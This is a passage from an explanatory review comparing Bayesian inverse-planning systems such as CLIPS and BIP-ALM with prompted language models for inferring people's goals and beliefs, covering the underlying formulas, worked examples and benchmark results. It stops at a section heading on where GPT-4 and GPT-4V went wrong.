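# Inferring goals and beliefs: Bayesian inverse planning with language models compared with prompted language models

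## The two approaches and how they are tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to an agent and use them to explain or predict its behaviour. It matters for AI assistants because an assistant that misreads what someone wants will help with the wrong thing.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person setting a dinner table with a robot's help. The person puts out three plates and then asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, so the robot has to combine it with the person's actions to work out that it should bring three of each.

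Researchers have built two kinds of system for problems like this. A prompted model is a language model that receives the scene and the question and answers directly, with or without written-out reasoning. A hybrid is a program that explicitly calculates the probability of each goal or belief, using a language model for one or more parts of the calculation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, divide 19 published methods in much the same way, into prompting and model-based inference.

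### Inverse planning

Hybrids use inverse planning, a calculation that is older than today's language models. Ordinary planning works out actions from a goal, while inverse planning infers an agent's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would make a roughly rational planner act as the agent did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) set out the framework for goals in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended it to beliefs in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Both papers offer it as a theory of how people understand each other, which is one reason later tests of machines so often use human judgments as the standard.

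The core is Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(action 1 | goal, belief) × P(action 2 | goal, belief) × …

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a goal and a belief after seeing the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior, their probability before seeing the evidence. The remaining factors make up the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal and belief. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the product for every candidate pair of goal and belief, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

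To get the likelihood, the observer needs a rule for how agents choose actions. The usual choice is a Boltzmann distribution, which makes an action exponentially less probable as its cost rises:

P(action | goal, belief) = exp(−β × cost-to-go of this action) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost-to-go) over all available actions

The cost-to-go of an action is the total cost the agent can expect to incur before reaching the goal if it takes that action and acts sensibly afterwards. In a maze, this is roughly the number of steps remaining. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how consistently the agent chooses the action with the lowest cost-to-go. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a detour. Some papers write the same rule with expected utility, which is cost with the sign reversed.

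For example, suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals, A or B, and β is 1. After a step right, the remaining cost is 3 if the goal is A and 5 if it is B. After a step left, it is 5 for A and 3 for B. An agent that wants A therefore steps right with probability exp(−3) ÷ (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), which is 0.88, and an agent that wants B steps right with probability 0.12. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability of A after one step right is also 0.88. A second step right, with the same difference in cost, raises it to 0.98.

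Language enters the same product. Suppose that after the first step the agent gives an instruction, and that someone who wanted A would phrase it that way with probability 0.2, against 0.6 for someone who wanted B. The weights become 0.88 × 0.2 for A and 0.12 × 0.6 for B, and A falls to 0.71. The step still counts for more than the words, though not by much. (Multiplying them like this assumes that, once the goal is fixed, the step tells the observer nothing further about the choice of words.)

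The answer depends on β. One step right would have raised the probability of A to only 0.73 with β at 0.5, but to 0.98 with β at 2. The answer depends just as much on the list of candidate goals. In the 2009 study, Baker and colleagues showed people short animations of an agent moving through a maze towards one of three marked objects, and compared people's guesses about its goal with several versions of the model. A version in which each agent keeps a single goal throughout matched people best at β = 0.5, while a version in which agents could change their minds did best at β = 2. When the list of explanations is too short, the model has to treat purposeful behaviour as noise, and the agent as less rational than it is.

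Actions that the agent did not take are also evidence. In some mazes, a wall had a gap in it, and the shortest way to object B led through the gap. When the agent walked around the wall instead, people judged B a less probable goal than when the agent took the same path around a solid wall. The formula produces this result without a special rule, because the gap provides a shorter route to B and so makes the long way round less probable for an agent heading there.

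### Acting on a belief instead of the facts

So far the agent has known where everything is. Under partial observability, the agent sees only part of its surroundings and acts on its belief about the world, not on the true state. If that belief differs from the true state, it is a false belief.

Suppose that a bowl is in the cupboard on the right and a mug is in the dishwasher on the left. A man takes two steps to the right, with the same costs as before. An observer who ignores his beliefs gives a probability of 0.98 that he wants the bowl. But he might instead want the mug and wrongly believe that it is in the cupboard. The cupboard would then be the sensible place to go, so the two steps are exactly as probable as if he wanted the bowl. With equal priors on the three hypotheses, the probability that he wants the bowl and the probability that he is looking for the mug in the wrong place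 are each just under 0.50. The remaining 0.01 is the probability that he wants the mug and knows where it is. If he then opens the cupboard, sees the bowl and shuts the door without taking it, it becomes very improbable that he wants the bowl.

The prior affects the result a good deal. An observer who considers such mistakes rare might assign a prior of 0.05 to this one, 0.50 to the bowl, and 0.45 to the mug with a true belief. After two steps, the posterior probability of the bowl would be 0.90.

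Baker and colleagues tested people on this kind of inference in 2017, using a scenario in which a student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. The student can see the Korean truck from the office but walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck. Observers conclude that the student most wanted Mexican food and falsely believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model reaches this conclusion with three linked probabilities: what the agent can see from a given position, how its belief changes after seeing it, and which action it takes given the new belief and its desires. Most later papers call this structure a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a term from the planning literature.

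Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs. Across 73 scenarios, the model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A reduced version, in which the agent always knows the truth, had a correlation of about zero with the belief ratings, as expected for a model without false beliefs. It also did worse on desires, at 0.72, because an observer who gets the beliefs wrong will often get the goals wrong too.

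### What the language model does in a hybrid

In these early studies, the researchers wrote the map, the list of goals, the possible beliefs and the costs by hand. This is manageable for a campus with two parking spots but infeasible for an ordinary kitchen. Hybrids use a language model, called the backend model, for some of this work. It can perform four tasks.

A language model can translate the scene into symbols. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to turn a written description of an apartment into statements such as In(apple, fridge), which a program can update as the person moves around.

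A language model can propose hypotheses. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o generate 20 candidate descriptions of a diner's tastes, including one in which the diner chooses at random.

The third job is to score an action or an utterance. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a researcher can describe a goal, a belief and a situation and get the probability of the observed action as a continuation. The same method gives the probability that someone with a certain plan would phrase a request in a certain way.

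Finally, the language model can write the agent model, which specifies what goals, beliefs and costs exist and how they lead to actions. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models…* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system in which the language model reads the instructions for a puzzle and writes both the rules of the environment and the agent model as code. It leaves beliefs out of the agent model when the agent can see everything. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for all four jobs.

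| Hybrid | Source of the candidate goals and beliefs | Source of the action probabilities | Source of the agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Researchers | Planner (language model for utterances) | Researchers |
| BIP-ALM (Jin and colleagues) | The question's two answer options | Language model | Researchers |
| LIRAS (Ying and colleagues) | Language model | Planner | Language model |
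| AutoToM (Zhang and colleagues) | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| LAIP (Gelpí and colleagues) | Language model | Language model | Researchers |

The systems differ most in where their action probabilities come from, as the column on action probabilities shows. In CLIPS and LIRAS, a search algorithm computes the costs-to-go, and the Boltzmann formula turns them into probabilities. The other three run no planner and get their action probabilities from a language model, so the assumption that people act sensibly rests on what that model has learned about how people behave. Researchers then don't have to describe every environment formally, but the probabilities can be poor. Jin and colleagues list inaccurate action likelihoods among the failures of their own system.

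Even when the arithmetic is exact, the posterior can be wrong if the language model supplies bad probabilities. If the model had estimated the probability of a step to the right as 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B, two such steps would have given A a posterior of 0.69 instead of 0.98. Priors are also a weakness, because several of these systems treat all the candidates as equally likely at the start. This keeps the researchers' preferences out of the result but also ignores what people know about which goals are more common.

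### Prompted models

The simplest alternative is direct prompting, in which the language model receives the story, the question and any answer options, and replies. Papers often call this zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no solved examples. Chain-of-thought prompting adds an instruction to write out the reasoning first. The version in *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) ends with "Reason step by step before answering." Reasoning models, such as o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1, don't need this instruction because their developers trained them to produce a long chain of reasoning before every answer.

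Perspective-taking prompts specifically target false beliefs. Wilf and colleagues based their method, SimToM, on simulation theory, a view in cognitive science that people understand others by first putting themselves in their position. In one of their examples, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man swaps it for oat milk while she is not looking, and she then adds cinnamon. The model is asked which latte she believes the customer got. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it often names the drink the customer really received. SimToM uses two separate prompts. In the first, the model lists only the events the woman knows about. In the second, it answers the question from that shortened story, which no longer mentions oat milk. The shortened story is a rough substitute for the belief term in the Bayesian formula, but SimToM has no counterpart to the likelihood, so it does not help weigh one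 goal against another.

Results on ToMi, a set of short stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology, show how much the wording of a prompt matters. (In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally believes the ball is.) On the false-belief questions, GPT-4 scored 25.5% with a direct prompt, 74.25% with chain-of-thought and 87.75% with SimToM. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, chain-of-thought lowered the score from 67.25% to 34%, while SimToM raised it to 81%. Both models are now several generations old, but a prompted model's score still depends on the prompt as well as the model, so outscoring a carelessly prompted model is only weak evidence for a hybrid.

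If a hybrid built on a strong language model beats a weaker model prompted directly, the difference may be due to the stronger backend model. A cleaner comparison is the same-backend gap, which is the hybrid's score minus the score of its own backend model prompted directly.

### Measures

Most of the experiments use one or more of four measures. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Many of the questions offer two options, so guessing gives 50%. In a typical question from Jin and colleagues, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that has no cupcake in it. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one inside? Neither option is certain, but her walk to the cabinet makes "yes" much more likely. On a test of 600 such questions, guessing would score within about four points of 50% in 95% of cases. Some scores are far below 50%, which can happen when a model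 refuses to answer or consistently reports the true state of the world when the question is about a belief. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so a posterior of 0.51 for the right option counts the same as one of 0.98.

The probability given to the true goal measures confidence. The highest achievable value is usually below 1, because the evidence may not show which goal is true. In the example with goals A and B, a perfect observer who has seen one step can give the true goal only 0.88. To be scored on this measure, a prompted model has to state its probabilities as numbers, which is a somewhat different task from choosing an answer.

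Often there is no correct answer to compare with, only better and worse judgments. Ying and colleagues make this point about graded judgments of mental states, and they use the correlation between a system's ratings and the average ratings of human participants. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect straight-line relation. It is insensitive to scale, so a system whose ratings are all too close to the middle of the scale can still reach a high value. A much simpler rule can also score almost as high as the full model. In the first of the 2009 maze experiments, the best version of inverse planning correlated at 0.97 with people's judgments, but a crude rule that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96. Baker and colleagues had to examine the cases where the two disagree to show that people take the whole path into account. In the 2017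 study, the full model correlated at 0.78 with people's judgments of beliefs, and a set of simple motion cues fitted to the ratings reached 0.77. A high correlation is therefore strong evidence for a model only where simpler rules predict something different.

Speedup measures performance on goal-assistance tasks, in which a helper must infer a person's goal and help achieve it sooner. *NOPA* (2023), a paper on home assistants by Xavier Puig and colleagues, defines it as the time the person needs alone divided by the time needed with the helper, minus one. If a table takes 60 steps to set alone and 48 with help, the speedup is 60 ÷ 48 − 1, or 25%. It is negative when the helper slows the person down. Speedup comes closest to what a user would care about, but it depends on both goal inference and planning, and a helper that infers the goal perfectly can still plan badly. Zhang and colleagues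 control for this by using the same planner with every goal-inference method.

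## Following ambiguous instructions: CLIPS against GPT-4V

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) is an assistant for situations like the one with the forks and knives, where the words of a request don't make clear what the speaker wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with GPT-4V, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and with reduced versions of CLIPS.

Most of the CLIPS paper's results come from Doors, Keys & Gems, a grid puzzle. LaBToM, a later system for inferring beliefs, uses a related one. A human player wants one of four coloured gems, and locked doors often stand in the way. A key opens only doors of its own colour and disappears after one use. A robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems, and it doesn't know which gem the human wants. The human usually makes a few moves and then gives one instruction, and the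 robot has to help. The instruction can be ambiguous, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys on the grid.

### From a plan to a sentence

CLIPS models the human as planning for both players at once. For each gem, it applies the Boltzmann formula to the human's and the robot's moves. The resulting joint plan covers what the human would do if that gem were the goal and what the human would expect the robot to do. This avoids a regress in which the human reasons about what the robot thinks the human intends, and so on.

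Because how rational people are and how they like to divide the work are unknown, CLIPS averages over 33 values of the rationality parameter β between 1/8 and 32, and over four sets of action costs. In every set, picking up a key has a cost of 5 for the human and 1 for the robot, so it makes sense for the human to ask for a key even when they could fetch it themselves. The sets differ in the robot's cost for unlocking a door and in the costs of the human's other actions.

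The next step links plans to words. People rarely recite a whole plan, so CLIPS runs the joint plan forward, keeps the actions worth mentioning, and picks up to three of them at random to form a command. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues decided by hand which actions are worth mentioning: picking up a key, handing one over and unlocking a door. A command is a line of symbols that means, for instance, "the robot hands the human a key, and the key is red". The language model then supplies the probability that a person with this command in mind would use the words that the human used. Different commands can lead to the same sentence, so CLIPS adds up the possibilities:

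P(instruction | plan) = the sum, over all commands, of P(instruction | command) × P(command | plan)

The language model has no other role. For the grid puzzles it was curie, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, and its prompt contained 18 examples of commands paired with sentences. Curie is a base model, meaning that OpenAI trained it to continue text but not to follow instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose base models because instruction-tuned models can be overconfident, putting too much probability on a few phrasings, and a likelihood also needs sensible values for other plausible phrasings.

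Bayes' rule then combines the probabilities of the instruction and of the human's moves, starting from an equal prior for every gem. There are few enough combinations for the program to go through them all, so the calculation is exact, given the model.

The robot often has to act while the human's goal is still uncertain. For each action, CLIPS averages the cost-to-go over the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, and the robot takes the action with the lowest average. In one problem, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. Door 2 suits the more probable goal, the blue gem, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. Suppose the blue gem has a probability of 0.7 and the green gem 0.3. Suppose also that the cost-to-go after opening Door 2 is 10 for the blue gem and 50 for the green gem, while after opening Door 3 it is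 14 for either. The expected cost is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 for Door 2 and 14 for Door 3, so the robot opens Door 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a robot that sampled one goal from the posterior and served only that goal. It opened Door 2 in this problem 66% of the time.

### Bringing two keys when the human asks for one

In another problem, the human asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS brings both keys, while a literal helper brings one and leaves the human to deal with the other door.

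The joint plan for the red gem uses two red keys. A command can mention only part of a plan, so someone with this plan might ask for just one red key. CLIPS therefore doesn't rule out the red gem when the request is incomplete, and the human's moves and words together make it the probable goal. The robot then chooses its actions by how they affect the cost of reaching that goal. This cost stays high until both keys are available.

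The instruction thus affects the robot's behaviour only as evidence about the goal. Because the robot acts on the goal it infers rather than on the command itself, it can do more than the human asked, but a wrong inference can also mislead it. In one of the 30 grid problems, the human moved inefficiently towards the gem they wanted, so CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and the robot confidently did the wrong things.

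### Why the helper must not treat its own moves as evidence

A joint plan assigns probabilities to the robot's moves as well as the human's. A helper should not use both as evidence, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier work on cooperation did so.

Suppose that the human wants either a green gem within easy reach or a blue gem behind a locked door, with equal priors. In the joint plan for the green gem, the robot has little to do and waits each turn with probability 0.9. In the plan for the blue gem, it should be fetching a key and waits with probability 0.3. The robot doesn't yet know the goal, so it waits for three turns. If it counted its own waiting as evidence of the goal, each turn would triple the odds of the green gem, raising its probability to 27/28, or about 0.96, after three turns. The robot would then conclude that the human doesn't need help, regardless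 of what the human had done, and would keep waiting.

The robot chooses its moves based on its own uncertain guess about the goal, not on the human's plan, so they give no evidence about that plan. CLIPS therefore leaves their probabilities out of the likelihood and keeps only those of the human's moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express this with the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. It marks a variable as set from outside, which means its value gives no evidence about its usual causes. The robot's moves still change the state of the grid, and CLIPS takes the new state into account when it interprets what the human does next.

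An outside observer watching a team that already shares a plan should count both players' moves. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled this case in the forerunner of CLIPS, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), which used the same puzzle, joint planning and curie to infer a team's goal. They treated the human and the robot as a single mind. They acknowledged that this is peculiar, because a single mind would have no reason to give itself instructions, but defended it as an approximation that saves the observer from modelling each player's beliefs about the other.

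Each of the 20 animations began with an instruction. In one, the human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The human can already reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door, so the request suggests the human wants the yellow or the blue gem. Across all the animations, before anyone had moved, the model gave the true gem an average probability of 0.64. Without the instruction, it could only divide its probability equally, at 0.25 for each gem. People gave the true gem an average of 0.51 with the instruction and 0.23 without it. By the last judgment point, when the team had nearly reached the gem, all four averages were above 0.9. An instruction therefore helps most at the beginning, when a helper can also save the most time.

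The model's judgments had a correlation of 0.965 with those of people who had read the instructions. When the model ignored the instructions, the correlation was still 0.87, so the moves alone accounted for much of the agreement. Ying and colleagues didn't test a prompted language model, but the work on CLIPS included that comparison.

### The experiment and its results

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 grid problems. Some instructions are ambiguous because several keys or doors fit them, and others are partial, such as a request for one red key. Some also mention what the human is about to do, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" In some problems, the goal remains uncertain even to an observer who considers both the moves and the words.

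One hundred participants in the United States each judged 15 problems, which gave 50 sets of ratings per problem. They ticked every gem they thought was likely to be the goal, and every key or door the robot should deal with. The researchers paid a bonus for correct answers, but ticking extra gems reduced it.

The table also includes the reduced versions of CLIPS and two literal helpers. The language-only version ignores the human's moves, and the action-only version ignores the instruction. The literal helpers use a language model to work out which command the human gave, without considering the human's goal or earlier moves. The efficient helper then satisfies that command the quickest way, while the naive helper picks at random among the keys or doors that fit. Precision is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones the method chose.

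| Method (30 grid problems) | Probability on true goal | Precision of help | Recall of help | Plan length relative to CLIPS | Correlation with human goal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – |
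| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 |

CLIPS did better than the average participant at both inferring the goal and choosing how to help. Its goal inferences were also closer to the average human rating than those of a typical participant, whose correlation with that average was 0.85. GPT-4V came last on every measure for which it has a score. Its goal-inference score of 0.29, with a standard error of 0.08, is indistinguishable from the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems.

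The plan lengths should be interpreted with some caution because the tests used a simulated human, who followed a joint plan to the goal and switched to working alone only when the robot was clearly not cooperating. CLIPS assumes that people behave in a similar way. The literal helpers were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had them stop after carrying out the command and leave the rest to the human.

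The other 25 problems take place in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, where the person may want to set a table, prepare ingredients or serve drinks. Each problem has 6 or 12 possible goals, and the language model was davinci-002, another base model from OpenAI. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for language only and 0.25 for actions only. Its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.87, so the robot brought everything the person needed and sometimes more. Plans were 30% to 48% longer with the other methods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't run GPT-4V on these problems or collect human ratings for them, so the household results don't show how CLIPS compares with a prompted model.

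### What the reduced versions show

The reduced versions have the same planner, language model, grid description and list of goals as CLIPS, and differ only in the evidence they use. The score drops from 0.74 to 0.55 without the human's moves and to 0.31 without the words, so the drops measure how much each kind of evidence adds to the other. GPT-4V differs from CLIPS in almost every respect, so its score can't be traced to any one difference.

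The language-only version and the literal helpers both rely on the instruction alone, but the language-only version infers which goal and plan would have led someone to say it. Its precision was 0.90, against 0.65 for the efficient literal helper, and its recall was 0.83, against 0.54. This is the best evidence in the experiment that explicitly modeling the speaker's planning is useful. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the literal helpers used a different language model on the grid puzzles. A helper that does only what the human asks will also inevitably score poorly on partial instructions.

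The low score for actions alone partly reflects a design choice. The researchers stopped updating the probabilities once the human had spoken, so that CLIPS would have the same information as the human raters. When they let the robot keep learning from the human's later moves, the action-only version's precision on the grid rose from 0.43 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.90. In VirtualHome, its plans were then only 3% longer than those of standard CLIPS. A robot that can keep watching the human depends less on understanding the request, but it starts helping later.

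### How much the GPT-4V score can show

GPT-4V received the rules of the game, the instruction and a single image, the final frame of the animation people had watched. It had to name the most likely gem and the keys or doors the robot should deal with. CLIPS received an exact symbolic description of the grid and the full sequence of the human's moves, so it did not have to recognise keys in an image or work out which door blocks which gem.

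GPT-4V's written answers suggest that much of its trouble was in reading the picture. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that it referred to labels that weren't there and failed to notice which gems were behind which doors. It otherwise reasoned consistently about means and ends, for example that a red key opens a red door and an open door gives access to a gem. The researchers suggested that a strong language model might do significantly better with a symbolic description of the grid, though they noted that producing one takes complex spatial reasoning. They didn't test a model with such a description, which would have helped separate errors in seeing the grid from errors in inferring the goal.

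GPT-4V's prompt contained no solved examples, which the researchers attributed to cost and rate limits, while Curie had 18 for a much narrower job. CLIPS also benefited from the researchers' knowledge of the problems. They manually set the action costs and the list of actions worth mentioning, and in VirtualHome they excluded commands about the speaker's own actions because no instruction in their dataset contained any. But the list of goals gave CLIPS no advantage on the grid, because the prompt told GPT-4V that the human wanted one of the four gems.

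In the paper's sample answers, GPT-4V names a single gem each time. This doesn't lower its average score on the probability measure, because if two gems are equally probable, naming one scores 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, the same average as giving each a probability of 0.5. It does lower the correlation with human ratings, which are often spread over several gems. The correlation of 0.10 therefore somewhat exaggerates the difference between CLIPS and GPT-4V, but naming a single gem can't explain why GPT-4V scores near chance on the true goal.

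The experiment doesn't compare the two approaches using the same language model, since nobody prompted curie to solve the puzzles directly. But curie, which CLIPS used, is smaller and older than GPT-4V, so a stronger language model can't explain CLIPS's lead. Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Research Statement*, emphasizes that CLIPS was 2.5 times as accurate as GPT-4V despite using a much smaller model. The ratio is correct, but CLIPS was given the map, while GPT-4V had to read it from a picture. Curie's size also matters little because its only task is to judge how someone might phrase a request for a key.

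A harder limitation is that CLIPS has to list every goal in advance and calculate a plan for each, which would be impractical in a real household. Zhi-Xuan reports progress on this with a related system that infers goals from actions alone. The system proposes plausible goals based on what the person has achieved so far, then checks them by inverse planning. It matched exact inference over as many as 800 goals, in as little as 0.08 seconds per action. CLIPS would still need a way to do the same with instructions, where the number of possible commands also grows.

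### Later claims and newer models

Claims about CLIPS have become broader since the original paper. In a May 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan writes that it achieves "much higher levels of reliability than LLMs can on their own". In the feature *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners*, NUS Computing at the National University of Singapore calls it dramatically more accurate and reliable than GPT-4V. The 2024 experiment supports the claim about GPT-4V on these puzzles, but not the claim about language models in general, because GPT-4V was the only prompted model it tested.

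No one appears to have published a rerun of the 30 grid problems with newer models. The CLIPS runs also can't be repeated exactly, because OpenAI had shut down curie by January 2024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect davinci-002 to give similar results.

The closest substitute comes from Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*. They adapted 16 of the grids, wrote 20 new problems for them, and gave language models the grid as text. Eight of the instructions were clear and 12 were incomplete or ambiguous. One prompt explained the task with two worked problems. The other had seven examples with written-out reasoning, along with extra rules, one of which told the model to infer the desired gem from the human's movement, the instruction and the grid. Fifty-two human participants received the same information as the first prompt. The scores are the percentage of answers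 that matched the human player's goal:

| | Two worked problems | Seven reasoning examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Human participants | 80% | – |

With the better prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. These scores can't be compared with CLIPS's 0.74 or GPT-4V's 0.29, because the instructions and scoring differ and Saad and colleagues didn't run CLIPS. There were also only 20 problems, so each answer changes a score by five percentage points. Even so, changing the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 35 points, so GPT-4V's result, which came from a prompt with a picture and no examples, probably doesn't show the limit of what prompting can do.

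The case of the missing second key remained difficult. In one of the new problems, the human says, "Give me a red key for this door?", but two red doors block the way to the gem. DeepSeek-R1 fetched only the nearest key under both prompts and wrongly stated that walls blocked access to the other. This mistake concerns the map, not the person, and a planner with an exact map wouldn't make it. Saad and colleagues also limited the models' output to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which is very little for a reasoning model if the limit includes its chain of reasoning.

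Results from other tasks suggest that the form of the input would still matter for newer models. In a Stanford AI Lab test of spatial understanding, GPT-5.2 identified the orientation of objects correctly 97.9% of the time from text but only 14.3% from images. Gemini 3 Pro was correct 98.7% of the time from text and 23.9% from images. Rerunning the comparison with only a picture of the grid might therefore again measure mostly the models' visual perception.

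Planning has become less of an obstacle for language models. Zhi-Xuan restricted the language model in CLIPS to scoring sentences partly because such models were unreliable at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested newer models on problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain, and in two domains they matched or beat every conventional planner in the comparison. But good planning doesn't guarantee good goal inference. Ying and colleagues' LIRAS paper found factual mistakes in the reasoning model o3's explanations of its answers on a single-player version of the gem puzzle.

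Newer models also fill in incomplete instructions without any examples. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) found this for all the models it tested, from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The study also included a speaker for whom such interpretations were often wrong. When the feedback suggested that filling in an instruction would probably fail, Claude still did so in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. CLIPS could have a similar problem with this speaker, because it treats every instruction as a summary that may leave out part of the plan and has no separate hypothesis for a speaker who always means exactly what they say.

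## Questions about household videos: MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM

In the CLIPS experiments, the person could see the whole grid and never held a false belief. In MMToM-QA, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, the person has a limited view and can hold false beliefs. This simulated person searches a flat for an object, usually without knowing where it is, and the questions are about what the person wants or where they think the object is. Jin and colleagues also built a hybrid for these questions, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), and compared it with GPT-4 and GPT-4V. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts two people in the flat, who may help or mislead each other, and introduces a second hybrid, LIMP.

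### A question from MMToM-QA

The benchmark has 134 videos made in VirtualHome, the household simulator that also served for some of the CLIPS problems. A video shows 36 actions on average. Each of the 600 questions comes with a clip, a text describing the flat and the person's actions so far, and two possible answers. Here is one of them, reworded but with all its details:

- The bedroom has a sofa with three books and a cabinet with a plate, an apple, two wine glasses and a condiment bottle. The bathroom cabinet is empty. The living room has a desk, and a sofa with a book on it.
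- The kitchen has eight cabinets. The first holds a bag of chips, the third a dish bowl and a wine glass, the seventh two plates, and the rest nothing. There is a cupcake in the oven, a dish bowl and a plate in the fridge, a salmon and a condiment bottle in the microwave, and a water glass in the dishwasher. On the table are a plate, a water glass, an apple and a bottle of wine. There is also a sofa.
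- Mary walks from the living room to the kitchen. She opens and closes the second cabinet, the fourth cabinet, the dishwasher, the sixth cabinet, the seventh cabinet and finally the first.
- Is it more likely that Mary has been trying to get (a) a bag of chips or (b) a condiment bottle?

The answer is (b). Mary has just looked at the chips and shut the door, leaving them inside, and the nearest condiment bottle is in the microwave, which she hasn't opened.

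Half of the questions are about beliefs, and these come in three types. In two of them, the person is about to open a container, and the question is whether they think a certain object is inside, supposing they want it. The right answer is always that they do. These two types differ in whether the object is really there, and so in whether the belief is true. In the third type, the person has walked past a container and not gone back to it despite not finding the object elsewhere, so they probably think it isn't in that container.

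Mary's question belongs to one of four types of question about goals. In another, the person walks towards a container holding something they haven't seen yet, after ignoring the other candidate object earlier. In the third, the person has a false belief. For example, Mark is heading for a cabinet that contains a water glass, but he thinks there isn't one in it, so he probably wants something else. In the last type, the answer depends on where the person's path leads beyond the next container.

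A program produced the answer key by tracking what the person had seen and using the planner that generated their movements to rule out explanations that didn't fit. Each question pairs an explanation the program ruled out with one it didn't. Because the key comes from a form of inverse planning, it might favour a hybrid that works the same way. However, Jin and colleagues tested 120 of the questions with 180 participants, and for each question the majority chose the official answer.

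### How BIP-ALM works

BIP-ALM first turns the video and the text into symbols. A vision module builds a three-dimensional map of each frame and lists which objects are inside or close to which others. GPT-4 converts the text into statements of the same form and the question into two hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief. BIP-ALM then merges the two sets of statements, uses the text where they conflict, and divides the video into steps, one per action.

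Hand-written rules then track the person's belief, which is a list of places where the object could be. The list starts with every place. At each step the program works out what the person can see and removes the places where the object turns out not to be. After Mary searches the cabinets, the microwave is still on her list for the condiment bottle.

The language model's main job is to score the actions. Its prompt contains the goal, the state of the flat and the list of places, and BIP-ALM reads off the probability it gives to the action that the person actually took. The two hypotheses then compete:

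odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 = ratio of the probabilities of the latest action × ratio of the probabilities of the two beliefs, given what the person has seen × ratio of the probabilities of each earlier action

In one example, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. The task is to judge whether she thinks there is a water glass inside, supposing that she wants one. The language model assigns her action 1.82 times as high a probability if she holds this false belief as if she doesn't. If the two beliefs were equally probable beforehand, the probability that she holds the false one is 0.65. BIP-ALM chooses the right answer by a small margin.

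Jin and colleagues finetuned (further trained) two small language models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and LLaMA 2 with 7 billion, on 20,000 samples from 1,000 additional simulated videos. Each sample paired a state, a belief and a goal with the action that followed. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. It included no questions and answers, so the models learned how the simulated people behave rather than how to answer test questions.

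### Where GPT-4 and GPT-4V went wrong

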